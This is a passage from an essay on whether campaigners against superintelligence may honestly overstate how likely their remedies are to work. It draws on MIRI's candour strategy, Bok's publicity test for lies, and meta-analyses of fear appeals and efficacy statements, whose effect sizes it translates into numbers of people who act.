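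The book's website also argues for collective efficacy. *March to Stop Superintelligence* cites humanity's retreat from very large nuclear warheads and from some of the most dangerous bioweapons, and concludes, "We’ve done it before, and we can do it again." This claims only that people can do it, which is weaker than predicting that they will. The precedents are also imperfect, since no company expected to make a fortune from very large warheads.

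The page asks people to pledge to march in Washington, and the organisers will set a date once 100,000 have pledged. This is an honest solution to William James's problem of the train passengers, who would resist the robbers if each could count on the rest. Each person promises to march if enough others promise the same, and the count shows whether they have, so nobody has to say "Everyone will stand up with you" without evidence.

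The rule against claiming more than one believes applies to the danger as well as the remedy. In *AI Ethics*, the reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped say they are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares appear to be in "Where There's Life, There's Hope", the last chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review* reads the book's title as a claim about superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, and would add "probably" before "dies". A speaker who also doubts that the threat is certain has to include the "probably" when she repeats the title.

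### Stating the forecast whatever it is

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy is the plainest statement of the second approach. MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save its credibility. MIRI decided against this and wrote, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it."

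MIRI gives three reasons for stating its full message in public. First, other groups already take a diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Third, only the full message will motivate political measures as large as the ones MIRI wants. MIRI accepts that some people will discount what it says or stop inviting it.

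These are all reasons to think candour will succeed, not reasons to think deception is wrong. Anyone who adopted candour for these reasons alone would have to reconsider if experiments showed that a softer or more hopeful message worked better. MIRI offers no such experiments and admits that it finds the effects of its channels hard to measure.

The strategy also contains an efficacy claim. According to MIRI, policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI is blunt because it thinks policymakers won't pass such laws without this understanding. Saying that understanding would be enough is a bold claim of collective efficacy, because legislators could understand the danger perfectly and still fail to reach an agreement with a rival country. MIRI's forecast includes this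 claim, so the organisation gives its audience a reason to act while trying to say only what it believes.

That forecast has changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that if the leading AI companies were persuaded to stop, another company would destroy the world a little later. His 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* describes a ban that governments would enforce even at some risk of nuclear war, and treats its adoption as a miracle that would leave "a chance" that a child named Nina would live. He writes that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserve to be told honestly what that would take. In a 2024 newsletter MIRI reported that it had become more pessimistic about making AI safe in time but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. The 2025 book and MIRI's published answers about *The AI Doc* in 2026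 express the same view.

MIRI became hopeful about governments at about the time it started trying to persuade them, so a cynic might suspect that it adopted the hope to suit the work. MIRI says it changed its mind before it changed its work, but outsiders cannot easily check this. At least one sign suggests that MIRI does not express hope whenever it would be useful. In the discussion under *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, someone writing for the organisation volunteered something few fundraisers do, telling prospective donors that its next projects would differ from anything it had tried and that its record therefore could not help them much in judging those projects.

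The dispute between MIRI and its more cautious allies is more about tone than hope. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* says the cautious side wants to keep good relations with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to a clear case. Someone who privately expects extinction but tells a senator only that AI "raises serious safety concerns" has said nothing false. The cautious approach may allow this selectiveness, provided the senator is not badly misled, but under MIRI's approach the speaker has withheld what the senator most needed to know.

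### Urging action when the odds are low

Yudkowsky's forecast in 2022 was so bleak that people who agreed with it could struggle to stay motivated. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even though some actions would still be better than others. A speaker who makes a hopeful claim they doubt tries to solve this by changing what people believe. Yudkowsky instead proposed that people change their goal to helping humanity "die with dignity", which he measured by the log odds of survival.

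Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and taking their logarithm makes every doubling an equal step. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, and so does raising it from 1 per cent to just under 2 per cent. The two changes are equal on this scale, so a person who can't raise the chance of survival above a few per cent still has something to work for.

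Log odds are a misleading measure of lives saved, though. Doubling the odds of survival adds about 17 percentage points when the chance is even, but only about one point when it is 1 per cent. For small improvements, the gain from a fixed step in log odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of survival. This product is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.0099 at 1 per cent, about 25 times smaller. If effort moves the log odds by a fixed amount, a speaker who claims even odds when she believes the chance is 1 per cent also overstates the value of each listener's effort by a factor of about 25.

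Effort can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent would save an expected 800,000 of eight billion lives. So it is coherent to say "please help, although we will probably fail". The leader of an avalanche rescue can tell her team to keep digging when she thinks the buried skier is probably dead, because a small chance of saving a life justifies another hour's work. But she would be lying if she told the skier's parents that their daughter was probably alive.

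A speaker who urges someone to act implies that the action is worth the effort or sacrifice it requires, and that the speaker knows of nothing clearly better for that person to do. A slight improvement in the odds is enough to justify asking someone to write to a legislator, but a speaker would need much stronger grounds to advise someone to give up a career.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but calls the "die with dignity" framing "demotivating and depressing". It proposes a phrase from card games instead. An out is a card that would let a losing player win, and a player can play so as to win if it turns up without believing that it will.

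Assuming something because hope depends on it can slide into self-deception. Yudkowsky warned that people who assume one convenient falsehood because they think they are doomed otherwise seldom stop at one. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, there is only a one in a thousand chance that all three are true. Unlike a card player, someone making such a plan may not be able to calculate the odds.

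People whose forecasts are more optimistic can offer more hope without exaggerating. *Success without dignity* argues that the future of AI could go many ways and that luck might be enough to avoid a takeover. The piece is "not meant to make anyone relax", because effort matters most when the outcome is uncertain. This is consistent with the formula above, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 per cent.

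### Deception and the listener's judgement

If low odds can justify action, the speaker may not need to lie, and many people would object to the lie even if she did. In a tradition that goes back to Kant, deceiving someone is wrong because it prevents them from deciding for themselves. A voter who hears "this law will keep AI under control" from a speaker who doesn't believe it thinks she is weighing evidence about the law, but the speaker has decided for her by choosing the claim most likely to make her write a letter.

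Defenders make a good point that fear appeals already work on emotion. A photograph of a diseased lung doesn't present an argument, and MIRI mentions policymakers' children because the thought is hard to bear. If those methods are acceptable, defenders can argue, some extra hope should be too. One response is to reject all of these methods. *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns* (Clinical Correlations) describes a duty-based view on which it is wrong to cause anxiety and distress, whatever society gains. This view is consistent, but it would also forbid many accurate warnings, since even a doctor giving a cancer diagnosis can hardly avoid causing distress.

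A better response is to ask whether the person would still have reason to feel the emotion after learning how the speaker produced it. A smoker who learns that a campaign chose a photograph of a diseased lung to frighten him still has reason to fear lung disease, because smoking causes the damage shown. A voter loses her reason for confidence in a law if she learns that the speaker who promoted it privately gave it a 2 per cent chance of working. This test permits emotion that fits the facts. It also rules out some messages that look honest, such as a film that ends with swelling music and smiling children when nothing in the evidence has improved.

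### Bok's publicity test

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok offers a way to judge particular lies without banning all of them. She first asks whether a truthful alternative would do. If none would, she weighs the moral reasons for and against the lie. Then she asks whether reasonable people, including those who would be deceived, would accept the justification if they could debate it openly.

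The last step requires that the general practice be defensible in open debate. The liar need not confess to the people she is about to deceive, since that would defeat every lie. Here the practice would be something like "campaigners may overstate a remedy's chances when the danger is great enough." Reasonable people would probably reject it, because they would then have to discount every campaigner's optimism. This step rules out Sidgwick's suggestion that some justified acts must stay secret.

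A claim the speaker doubts may also fail at the first step, because the speaker has truthful alternatives. They can make conditional statements, give instructions, or ask for help while admitting that the odds are low.

Emergencies are the hardest cases for any rule against lying. Bok discusses a captain who is carrying refugees from Nazi Germany when a German patrol asks who is on board. He must answer at once, has no truthful way to protect them, and is deceiving people who intend murder. A campaigner for AI regulation, by contrast, speaks over months or years to people who have done nothing wrong, and can revise her message every week.

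A closer comparison is an usher who smells smoke in a crowded theatre and calmly announces a technical fault to prevent a stampede. Most of the audience would thank him. He lied about the danger, but he told the truth about the remedy, because the exits work. They would not be grateful for his calm if he had sent them towards a door he believed was locked.

The usher case suggests another defence, that the audience would consent afterwards. People saved by a false promise might forgive the speaker, but their forgiveness is poor evidence because it comes only from the outcome in which the lie worked. If the law failed and everyone died, nobody would be left to ask, and if the danger turned out to be small, people might resent the years they had spent on it. The consent that matters is the consent they would give before anyone knows the result. Some would give it, just as some patients ask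 a doctor not to tell them their prognosis. But those patients have asked, while a public speech also reaches people who would want the real figure.

Bok allows the public to consent in advance to deceptive practices that it has openly debated, such as unmarked police cars, but no public has agreed to let campaigners exaggerate the chances of preventing catastrophe.

### People plan their lives on forecasts

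Besides deciding whether to write a letter, people may use forecasts about AI to decide where to give money, which career to train for, whether to have children and how much to save. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts owe decision-makers candid assessments because knowledge has little practical value to someone who cannot tell how sound it is. It can even do harm if it creates unwarranted confidence.

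Exaggeration can harm the cause it is meant to help. Suppose 100 volunteers would work on the more promising of two remedies if they knew the truth, and each would do five units of good there. A speaker's false promise about the weaker remedy instead attracts 200 volunteers, who do two units each. The number of volunteers doubles, but the total good falls from 500 units to 400. Exaggeration does more good than the truth only if it increases effort by a larger factor than it reduces the value of that effort.

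Yudkowsky adds a reason specific to people who expect to fail. If they survive, it will probably be because something they did not foresee goes well, and they will then need others to believe them and change plans quickly. An audience that has heard years of false hope will have no particular reason to believe them when they report real grounds for hope.

The best objection to claiming only what the speaker believes is that the truth can damage plans too. A teenager who believes that AI will probably kill everyone might drop out of school, and she will have lost a great deal if the forecast is wrong. *Communicating Uncertainty* also concedes that experts can be so hesitant that people listen to others' overstated claims instead. These objections are serious, and they apply most strongly to speakers who treat a personal forecast as settled knowledge.

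Overconfidence can do harm even when the forecaster is sincere. *Communicating the Value and Values of Science* describes January 2015, when forecasts of up to three feet of snow led New York City to close its roads, schools and public transport. Less than a foot fell, and the head of the National Weather Service said the service needed to communicate uncertainty better. The radio host Rush Limbaugh used the mistake to ridicule climate models, so it also hurt scientists who had not made the forecast. Telling that teenager "I think this is more likely than not, and many people who have studied it disagree with me" gives her better grounds for staying in school than a promise the speaker doesn't believe.

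## Do threat messages fail without efficacy statements?

The campaigner who makes a hopeful claim she doubts assumes that a warning without an efficacy statement fails to move people, or backfires. Testing this assumption would ideally require three groups. One would hear nothing, another would hear about the threat and what to do about it, and the third would hear the same warning plus a statement that the action works. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the warning does harm, and comparing the last two would show what the efficacy statement adds. Few researchers have run such an experiment, so most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses of studies that have only some of these groups.

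### Five meta-analyses from 2000 to 2015

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, compiled the efficacy results of five earlier teams, which approached the problem differently: Witte and Allen (2000); de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007); Peters, Ruiter and Kok in *Threatening communication*; Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014); and Tannenbaum and colleagues.

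| Meta-analysis | Effect measured | Outcome | Comparisons | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Response efficacy statements, in mild and frightening messages alike | Behaviour | 12 | 0.26 |
| Witte and Allen | Self-efficacy statements, in mild and frightening messages alike | Behaviour | 11 | 0.25 |
| De Hoog and colleagues | How far response efficacy information changes the effect of severity | Behaviour | Not reported | 0.09, not significant |
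| De Hoog and colleagues | How far response efficacy information changes the effect of susceptibility | Behaviour | Not reported | 0.14, not significant |
| *Threatening communication* | Threat, when efficacy is high | Behaviour | 6 | 0.31 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Interventions that raised perceived response efficacy only | Intentions and behaviour | 8 | 0.38 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Interventions that raised perceived response efficacy and self-efficacy | Intentions and behaviour | 7 | 0.98 |
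| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Frightening messages with an efficacy statement | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 92 | 0.43 |

Witte and Allen's figures measure the overall benefit of efficacy statements, not whether frightening messages need them more than mild ones do. To test that, they sorted messages into four groups, by high or low threat and high or low efficacy, and compared the groups' averages. They concluded that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" efficacy messages. But they used an ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis, and they counted messages as high in efficacy even if they had only one of the two kinds of efficacy statement.

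De Hoog and colleagues tested for the interaction directly by checking whether severity and susceptibility had larger effects when people were also told that the remedy worked. Their four estimates, two for intentions and two for behaviour, ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against an interaction, because detecting one takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size. They had only six comparisons for the simple effect of response efficacy information on behaviour.

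Sheeran and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.98, but it is the least relevant to a speaker deciding whether to add a sentence about efficacy. They studied all interventions designed to make people feel more at risk, not only fear appeals, and grouped them by whether people's perceived efficacy rose. The 0.98 therefore describes interventions that had already changed what people believed about the remedy and about themselves. Those interventions may also have been longer, or better in other ways.

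### Six experiments on behaviour

Peters, Ruiter and Kok applied the strictest rule. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, which produces four groups, and that measured what people did. Six studies qualified, drawn from the publications in earlier meta-analyses and some others they found. Threat affected behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy affected behavior only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

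This result would explain why other analysts kept finding that more threat means more persuasion. If threat has an effect of 0.31 on people with high efficacy and none on people with low efficacy, a study with equal numbers of both will show an average effect of about 0.15. An analyst who ignores efficacy will see a small benefit from threat and conclude that it applies to everyone.

But "only" in a result like this normally means that the other effects were too uncertain to tell apart from zero. They can't both have been exactly zero. People who received the frightening message with high efficacy scored 0.71 above those who received it with low efficacy, and 0.31 above those who received the mild message with high efficacy. The mild-message group therefore scored about 0.40 above the group that received the frightening message with low efficacy.

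The remaining group received the mild message with low efficacy. If efficacy made no difference to mild messages, this group also scored about 0.40 above the starting point, and frightening people without efficacy did harm. If fear without efficacy did no harm, then efficacy must have helped by about 0.40 even in mild messages. The true values could also lie between these two cases. These calculations are rough because each d is an average across studies, but they show that the six experiments were consistent with backfiring and did not establish it.

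Tannenbaum and colleagues list the six-study analysis among the meta-analyses that found negative effects, but elsewhere they say it supports the weak efficacy hypothesis.

### The largest test of whether bare warnings backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted a much wider range of studies. They included experiments that compared people shown a message designed to frighten them with people shown a milder message, a neutral one or none. The experiments also had to measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour and report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Of 430 reports, 127 met these conditions. When a study had several comparison groups, they used the one that had received no message, if there was one, so d in those studies measures the effect of the frightening message compared with no message.

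They then split the samples by whether the frightening message contained an efficacy statement of either kind. The 154 samples without one had an average d of 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.13 to 0.29. The interval for the 92 samples with a statement was 0.31 to 0.55.

The interval for messages without an efficacy statement lies entirely above zero, so Tannenbaum and colleagues say the data disconfirm the strong efficacy hypothesis, which holds that such messages backfire. The two intervals do not overlap, which supports the weak efficacy hypothesis, that messages work less well without a statement than with one. The campaigner's premise is wrong as a general rule, because on average warnings without an efficacy statement did persuade people, though about half as well as warnings with one.

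Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether high fear backfires by comparing the most frightening message with the middle one in 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so raising fear beyond a moderate level had no detectable benefit or harm. Three of these samples came from Chu's roundworm experiment, and they fit poorly with the idea that fear needs efficacy. Going from moderate to high fear helped most among children who heard that the drug was least effective (d = 1.06). The difference was −0.18 for a moderately effective drug and 0.36 for the most effective one.

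Messages that used the word "death", as most warnings about AI catastrophe do, also had positive effects on average. The effect was 0.16 when researchers measured the outcome the same day and 0.35 when they waited more than two weeks. Only one category had a negative average. In its 18 samples, the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning. The average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, which includes zero.

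Individual studies did produce negative results. An anti-speeding experiment whose message had no efficacy statement produced a d of −0.65. But Witte herself, with Morrison, got a d of −0.32 from a safer-sex message for teenagers that did contain efficacy statements. Among 248 samples, some negative results will occur by chance, so a speaker can conclude very little from any one of them.

Single experiments can also make efficacy look essential or irrelevant. Wong and Cappella (2009) showed smokers anti-smoking messages with high or low efficacy, with more than 270 people in each comparison. The frightening messages had no effect on intentions to quit when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (d = 0.81). Wurtele and Maddux (1987) told women that inactivity put them at risk, and varied whether the message also said that exercise prevents heart attacks and that starting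 to exercise is easy. The threat raised intentions by 1.22 when the message made both claims and by 1.42 when it made neither, but each estimate comes from only 40 women and could easily be wrong by 0.6 in either direction.

### What the comparison between studies leaves open

The gap between 0.21 and 0.43 doesn't prove that efficacy statements made the messages more persuasive. Researchers randomly assigned people to a frightening message or a comparison group, but they didn't randomly assign efficacy statements to studies, so the studies with them may have differed in other ways. For example, messages that recommended a single action, such as getting a vaccine, also had an average effect of 0.43, while those that recommended repeated actions, such as regular exercise, averaged 0.21. If efficacy statements appeared mostly in messages about single actions, the type of action could explain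 the whole gap.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed these variables with regressions and got the same results. They do not say whether any regression included several variables at once, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the efficacy statement from that of the type of action. They say that such comparisons are correlational and ask other researchers to test them by experiment.

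The figures also do not refute the EPPM, which predicts fear control only in people who believe that nothing they can do will work. People who read a warning about tooth decay already know about toothbrushes and may well trust them. The average of 0.21 could combine a larger benefit for readers who already had confidence in the remedy with a smaller benefit, or some harm, for those who had none. So the data contradict the advice people often draw from the theory, that a message without a hopeful sentence will backfire, but they do not show how such a message affects people who have already despaired.

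### Why Kok and colleagues still call the belief false

In 2018 Kok, Peters and colleagues published a paper whose title refers to "the false belief in fear appeals". All three people who wrote the six-study meta-analysis were among its authors. They argued that threatening messages have no effect or may backfire unless people have both high self-efficacy and high response efficacy. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, they thought fear appeals work only in very rare cases and are popular because of an intuition that scaring people makes them change.

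Their main example was the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Studies had reported that these pictures work, but *Change of risk behaviour in young people* explains that Kok and colleagues found the results unconvincing because the studies had not taken smokers' self-efficacy into account. They had a similar objection to the much larger 2015 analysis. In their view, the theory predicts an interaction between threat and efficacy, which experiments that vary only threat cannot test, even when the results of many are averaged.

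Peters, Ruiter and Kok are right about the interaction between threat and efficacy, but their objection is weaker on whether a warning without an efficacy statement backfires. Testing that requires only a group that receives the warning and a group that doesn't. Most of the studies they excluded can contribute to that comparison, and the average result is positive.

Their insistence on measuring behaviour is more persuasive. Of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, 170 measured only one outcome, often an attitude or an intention. For behaviour alone, the effect of messages that emphasised only the severity of the harm had an interval from −0.08 to 0.42, so the true effect could have been zero. For messages that emphasised both severity and susceptibility, the interval was 0.24 to 0.63. A speaker who describes human extinction vividly but never says how likely it is resembles the first case,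 and she might do better to address likelihood before she worries about hope.

The 2018 paper drew at least seven commentaries, and critics accused Kok and colleagues of a one-sided view of the literature. Health organisations are also divided. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective. But the researchers agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both sides wanted smokers to have the best help that psychology can design, and thought that information about how to cope with a danger is useful.

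Researchers still disagree about whether fear helps once people have that information. Some opponents of fear appeals would leave out the fear and describe the benefits of acting instead. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies to support this approach for preventing infectious disease. That research compared messages about what people gain by acting with messages about what they lose by not acting, and a warning about losses can still include an efficacy statement. The six experiments that Kok's group trusts most do not obviously support dropping the threat either, because they showed a reliable benefit from efficacy only when threat was high.

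### Which efficacy statements help

Most of the earlier meta-analyses did not separate the claim that a remedy works from the claim that people can carry it out, and none distinguished messages that omit efficacy from messages that deny it. Both distinctions matter to a pessimistic speaker, and Bigsby and Albarracín tried to make them.

They started with Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of studies and searched for others up to September 2019. A study had to compare a frightening message with a milder one, a message that was not a fear appeal, or no message, and it had to measure intentions or behaviour, not just attitudes. It also had to describe its messages well enough for coders to tell what the messages claimed about efficacy. Of 821 manuscripts, 84 qualified, and these gave 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. The two analyses share many studies and one author, Dolores Albarracín,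 so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Coders then classed each frightening message's response efficacy information as positive, absent or negative, and did the same for self-efficacy. A message that advised using a condom and said this can prevent HIV infection counted as positive for response efficacy. A warning that people can catch HIV even while using one counted as negative. For self-efficacy, some readers in one experiment on bulimia read that asking for help would be easy, while others read that it would probably be difficult.

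| Information in the frightening message | Comparisons | Average d against milder or no message |
|---|---|---|
| Says the remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Doesn't say whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| Casts doubt on the remedy | 17 | 0.23 |
| Says people can carry it out | 44 | 0.29 |
| Doesn't say whether they can | 104 | 0.31 |
| Says carrying it out is hard | 10 | 0.09 |

Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.31, and positive response efficacy information was the only kind of information that reliably increased it. Messages with this information had an average effect 0.17 higher than messages without it. A regression on the same comparisons estimated the difference at 0.49, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.71. Bigsby and Albarracín do not explain why the two estimates are so far apart, so it is clearer that the information helps than how much it helps.

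Adding self-efficacy information had no detectable effect. Even messages with both self-efficacy and response efficacy statements did not differ reliably from the rest, which was surprising because the EPPM and protection motivation theory both recommend the combination. Experimenters may have written weaker self-efficacy statements than response efficacy statements, or many readers may already have known they could take the recommended action.

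The campaigner who expects regulation to fail can sincerely say that writing to a legislator is easy, but that is a self-efficacy statement. The type of statement that helped in these studies says the remedy works, which she doubts. A more cautious claim about the remedy might still help. The condom message said that prevention was possible, without promising that it would succeed every time, and coders still classed it as positive. Bigsby and Albarracín did not compare cautious statements with confident ones, and they call for research on how the strength of the claim affects persuasion.

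Most surprisingly, frightening messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect, even though in theory they should make people less willing to act. Messages that denied both kinds of efficacy also had a positive average effect (0.17), but this came from only eight comparisons. In the regression, denying both lowered the effect, but not by a statistically significant amount.

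These results don't show that telling people a remedy is useless does no harm. Only 17 comparisons included negative response efficacy information, partly because many researchers consider it unethical to reduce people's confidence in a protective action. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may also have written their frightening messages more persuasively than the mild ones, or that any mention of efficacy, good or bad, makes people think about what they can do. In some experiments, both the frightening and the mild message can cast doubt on the remedy, and d then measures the effect of the added fear rather than the effect of the doubt.

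### Why efficacy has a larger effect within experiments

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at studies that varied both fear and efficacy. Only 15 of the 84 manuscripts did so, and they supplied 19 comparisons with 2,166 participants. Within the groups that received the frightening message, Bigsby and Albarracín compared people whose version contained positive efficacy information with people whose version lacked it or contained negative information. The average difference was 0.79.

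Messages that varied only response efficacy had an effect of 0.73, and those that varied both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.81. This difference is too small to suggest that self-efficacy contributed anything. Only Wurtele and Maddux varied the two separately. The overall figure is close to the 0.71 that Peters, Ruiter and Kok found for efficacy under high threat, which measures much the same thing.

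The effect of 0.79 is much larger than the gap of 0.17 between studies, mainly because the two numbers measure different things. Suppose that, in any message, an efficacy statement raises people's willingness to act by 0.5 and frightening content raises it by 0.2. An experiment that adds the statement to a frightening message will find an effect of 0.5. An analyst who compares frightening messages with mild ones will find a difference of 0.2, both in studies where the two messages contain the statement and in studies where neither does. The analyst will therefore find no gap between the two sets of studies, although the statement works very well. Comparisons between studies partly hide the benefit of efficacy statements whenever the mild message has them too.

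The 0.79 also overstates what a speaker is likely to gain by adding an efficacy statement, because of what the control groups read. Some read a message that didn't mention efficacy, while others read that the remedy didn't work or was difficult. Someone who hears "breast self-examination is effective" will differ more from someone who hears "breast self-examination is less effective at detecting cancer" than from someone who hears neither. The campaigner is choosing between praising a law and leaving the praise out, but some of the 0.79 comes from experiments that compared praise with criticism.

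Experiments that vary efficacy deliberately also tend to make the two versions as different as possible, while in the larger analysis a single sentence could count as positive information. But a within-study comparison holds the topic, the audience and the rest of the message constant, which makes 0.79 better evidence that efficacy statements cause persuasion. The estimate is imprecise, though. The interval for response efficacy alone ran from 0.18 to 1.28, based on only 340 people.

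None of the pooled figures isolates the choice the campaigner faces. Together they suggest that a frightening message is likely to persuade more if it includes a believable claim that a remedy works, but how much more is very uncertain. Since a warning alone has some effect on average, a false promise can be justified only by the persuasion it adds to that effect.

### From effect sizes to people

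An effect size is hard to weigh against the cost of deceiving anyone until it becomes a number of people. One way to convert it is to imagine that everyone has some level of willingness to act, that these levels follow a bell curve, and that people act when their willingness passes a fixed threshold. A message moves the whole curve towards the threshold by d standard deviations. The share of people who act is then:

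share who act = Φ(z + d)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and z is the point that has the comparison group's share below it. If 20 per cent of the comparison group would act, z is −0.84. Tannenbaum and colleagues' average d for messages without efficacy statements is 0.21, so z + d is −0.63 and about 26 per cent would act. Their average for messages with a statement is 0.43, so z + d is −0.41 and about 34 per cent would act.

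Out of 1,000 people, then, 200 would act without the frightening message, about 260 after a warning alone, and about 340 after a warning with an efficacy statement. The statement adds at most about 80 people, since other features of the studies may explain part of the difference.

The gain is smaller for actions that few people take. If 2 per cent would write to a legislator anyway, the same effect sizes give about 3.3 per cent after a bare warning and 5.2 per cent after one with an efficacy statement. By contrast, if 20 per cent of people would act after a frightening message without positive efficacy information, an effect of 0.79 would raise that to about 48 per cent. A campaigner who relies on the 0.79 will therefore expect the hopeful claim to lead far more people to act than a campaigner who relies on the gap between studies.

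All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the message moves everyone by the same amount. If it strongly moves a few people who were already close to acting, more people will act than the formula predicts, and if it mostly affects people far from acting, fewer will. The calculation also treats an effect on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour as an effect on behaviour alone.

That last assumption is probably too generous. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes, intentions and people's search for information. The effects were larger on outcomes such as attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus vaccination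 with or without a fear appeal, and found no detectable difference between the groups in the share who then got the vaccine.

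## Do findings on personal health carry over to nuclear war and climate change?

One citizen can barely reduce the risk of nuclear war, climate change or loss of control of AI, and any reduction benefits people who did nothing as much as people who helped. The campaigner who promises that an AI law will work relies mostly on research into dangers that people can avert alone, such as tetanus. The first half of step 2 in her argument therefore needs a separate test of whether the findings on personal health hold for catastrophes that people can only prevent together.

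The difference is clearest from the point of view of someone deciding whether to act:

fall in my own risk = chance that my action decides the outcome × fall in the risk if the group succeeds

The first factor is 1 for a tetanus vaccine but tiny for a shared danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would lower the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points and that one letter has a one in a million chance of deciding whether the law passes. The letter lowers its writer's own risk by 0.05 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million. If she cares only about her own safety, she would gain more by checking her smoke alarm. But the letter also saves an expected 400 of the world's eight billion people, so it is well worth writing if she cares about others.

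Witte's model doesn't specify whether frightened readers judge efficacy by what their own letter would do or by what all the letters would do together. If they consider only their own letter, efficacy is close to zero, and warnings about shared dangers should push nearly everyone into fear control. If they consider all the letters, their response depends on collective efficacy, which a speaker can try to raise.

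Hopeful statements could matter more for AI than for tooth decay, because few people have a settled view on whether governments could enforce a treaty. But someone who hears that thousands of people are writing letters may leave the work to them. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Average effects by topic

Most of the experiments concern health. Health was the topic of 80 per cent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's sample, and of 202 of the 245 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted into health and other topics. Both teams also calculated the average effect of frightening messages separately for narrower topics.

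| Topic | Tannenbaum and colleagues: d (samples) | Bigsby and Albarracín: d (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and society | 0.24 (13) | 0.06 (11) |
| Cancer | 0.16 (26) | 0.55 (16) |
| Dental hygiene | 0.06 (14) | 0.10 (11) |
| Driving | 0.11 (27) | 0.13 (6) |
| Smoking | 0.26 (40) | 0.27 (29) |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.37 (33) | 0.32 (33) |
| Alcohol and drugs | 0.49 (20) | 0.25 (8) |

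In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, frightening messages about the environment and society had almost no effect, averaging 0.06 compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. If 200 people in 1,000 would act anyway, an effect of 0.06 raises the number to about 217, and an effect of 0.55 raises it to about 385. Their interval for the environmental messages, 0.02 to 0.11, looks too narrow. The 11 comparisons had 2,228 participants in total, so chance alone creates an uncertainty of about 0.08 in either direction, and the true average could be zero.

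Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average of 0.24 for a similar category, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45, and no significant differences between topics. Health messages averaged 0.28 and all other messages 0.31. Part of the gap between the two analyses may exist because Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes, which Bigsby and Albarracín left out. Frightening people about a shared danger may change their opinion of a policy more than their willingness to act in support of it. But the analyses also used partly different studies, and Bigsby and Albarracín adjusted their averages for the efficacy information in the messages. The two analyses differ even more on cancer, in the opposite direction, so averages for single topics are probably unreliable.

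The figures also don't divide by whether a danger is personal or shared. Tooth decay is a personal danger, yet frightening messages about it worked about as poorly as the environmental messages Bigsby and Albarracín studied. The figures therefore leave open whether findings on health carry over to messages about AI. The experiments on nuclear war and climate change are more informative because they show which part of a message made a difference.

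### Threats to the listener, the family and the nation

In the early 1960s the American government encouraged citizens to prepare shelters against radioactive fallout, and several researchers tested ways of winning support for community shelters. A community shelter has something in common with both a vaccine and an arms treaty. Neighbours have to build it together, but it protects only the people inside and does not prevent war.

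*The Effects of Anxiety-Arousing Messages When Related to Personal, Familial, and Impersonal Referents* (Powell, 1965) varied who was in danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that strong threats to the listener made attitudes less favourable to the message (d = −0.52), strong threats to his family made them more favourable (d = 0.84), and strong threats to the nation made almost no difference (d = 0.01). All the participants were men, and none of the messages contained an efficacy statement.

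Each result comes from only 24 to 28 men and could easily be wrong by about 0.75 in either direction, so the figure for the nation is weak evidence that people ignore dangers that threaten everyone. The experiment gives some reason to think that threats to the family persuade better than threats to the listener, but the results are too imprecise to show reliably how threats to the family compare with threats to the nation. Fifty years later, Tannenbaum and colleagues still listed the difference between risks to oneself and risks to loved ones among the questions researchers had yet to explore.

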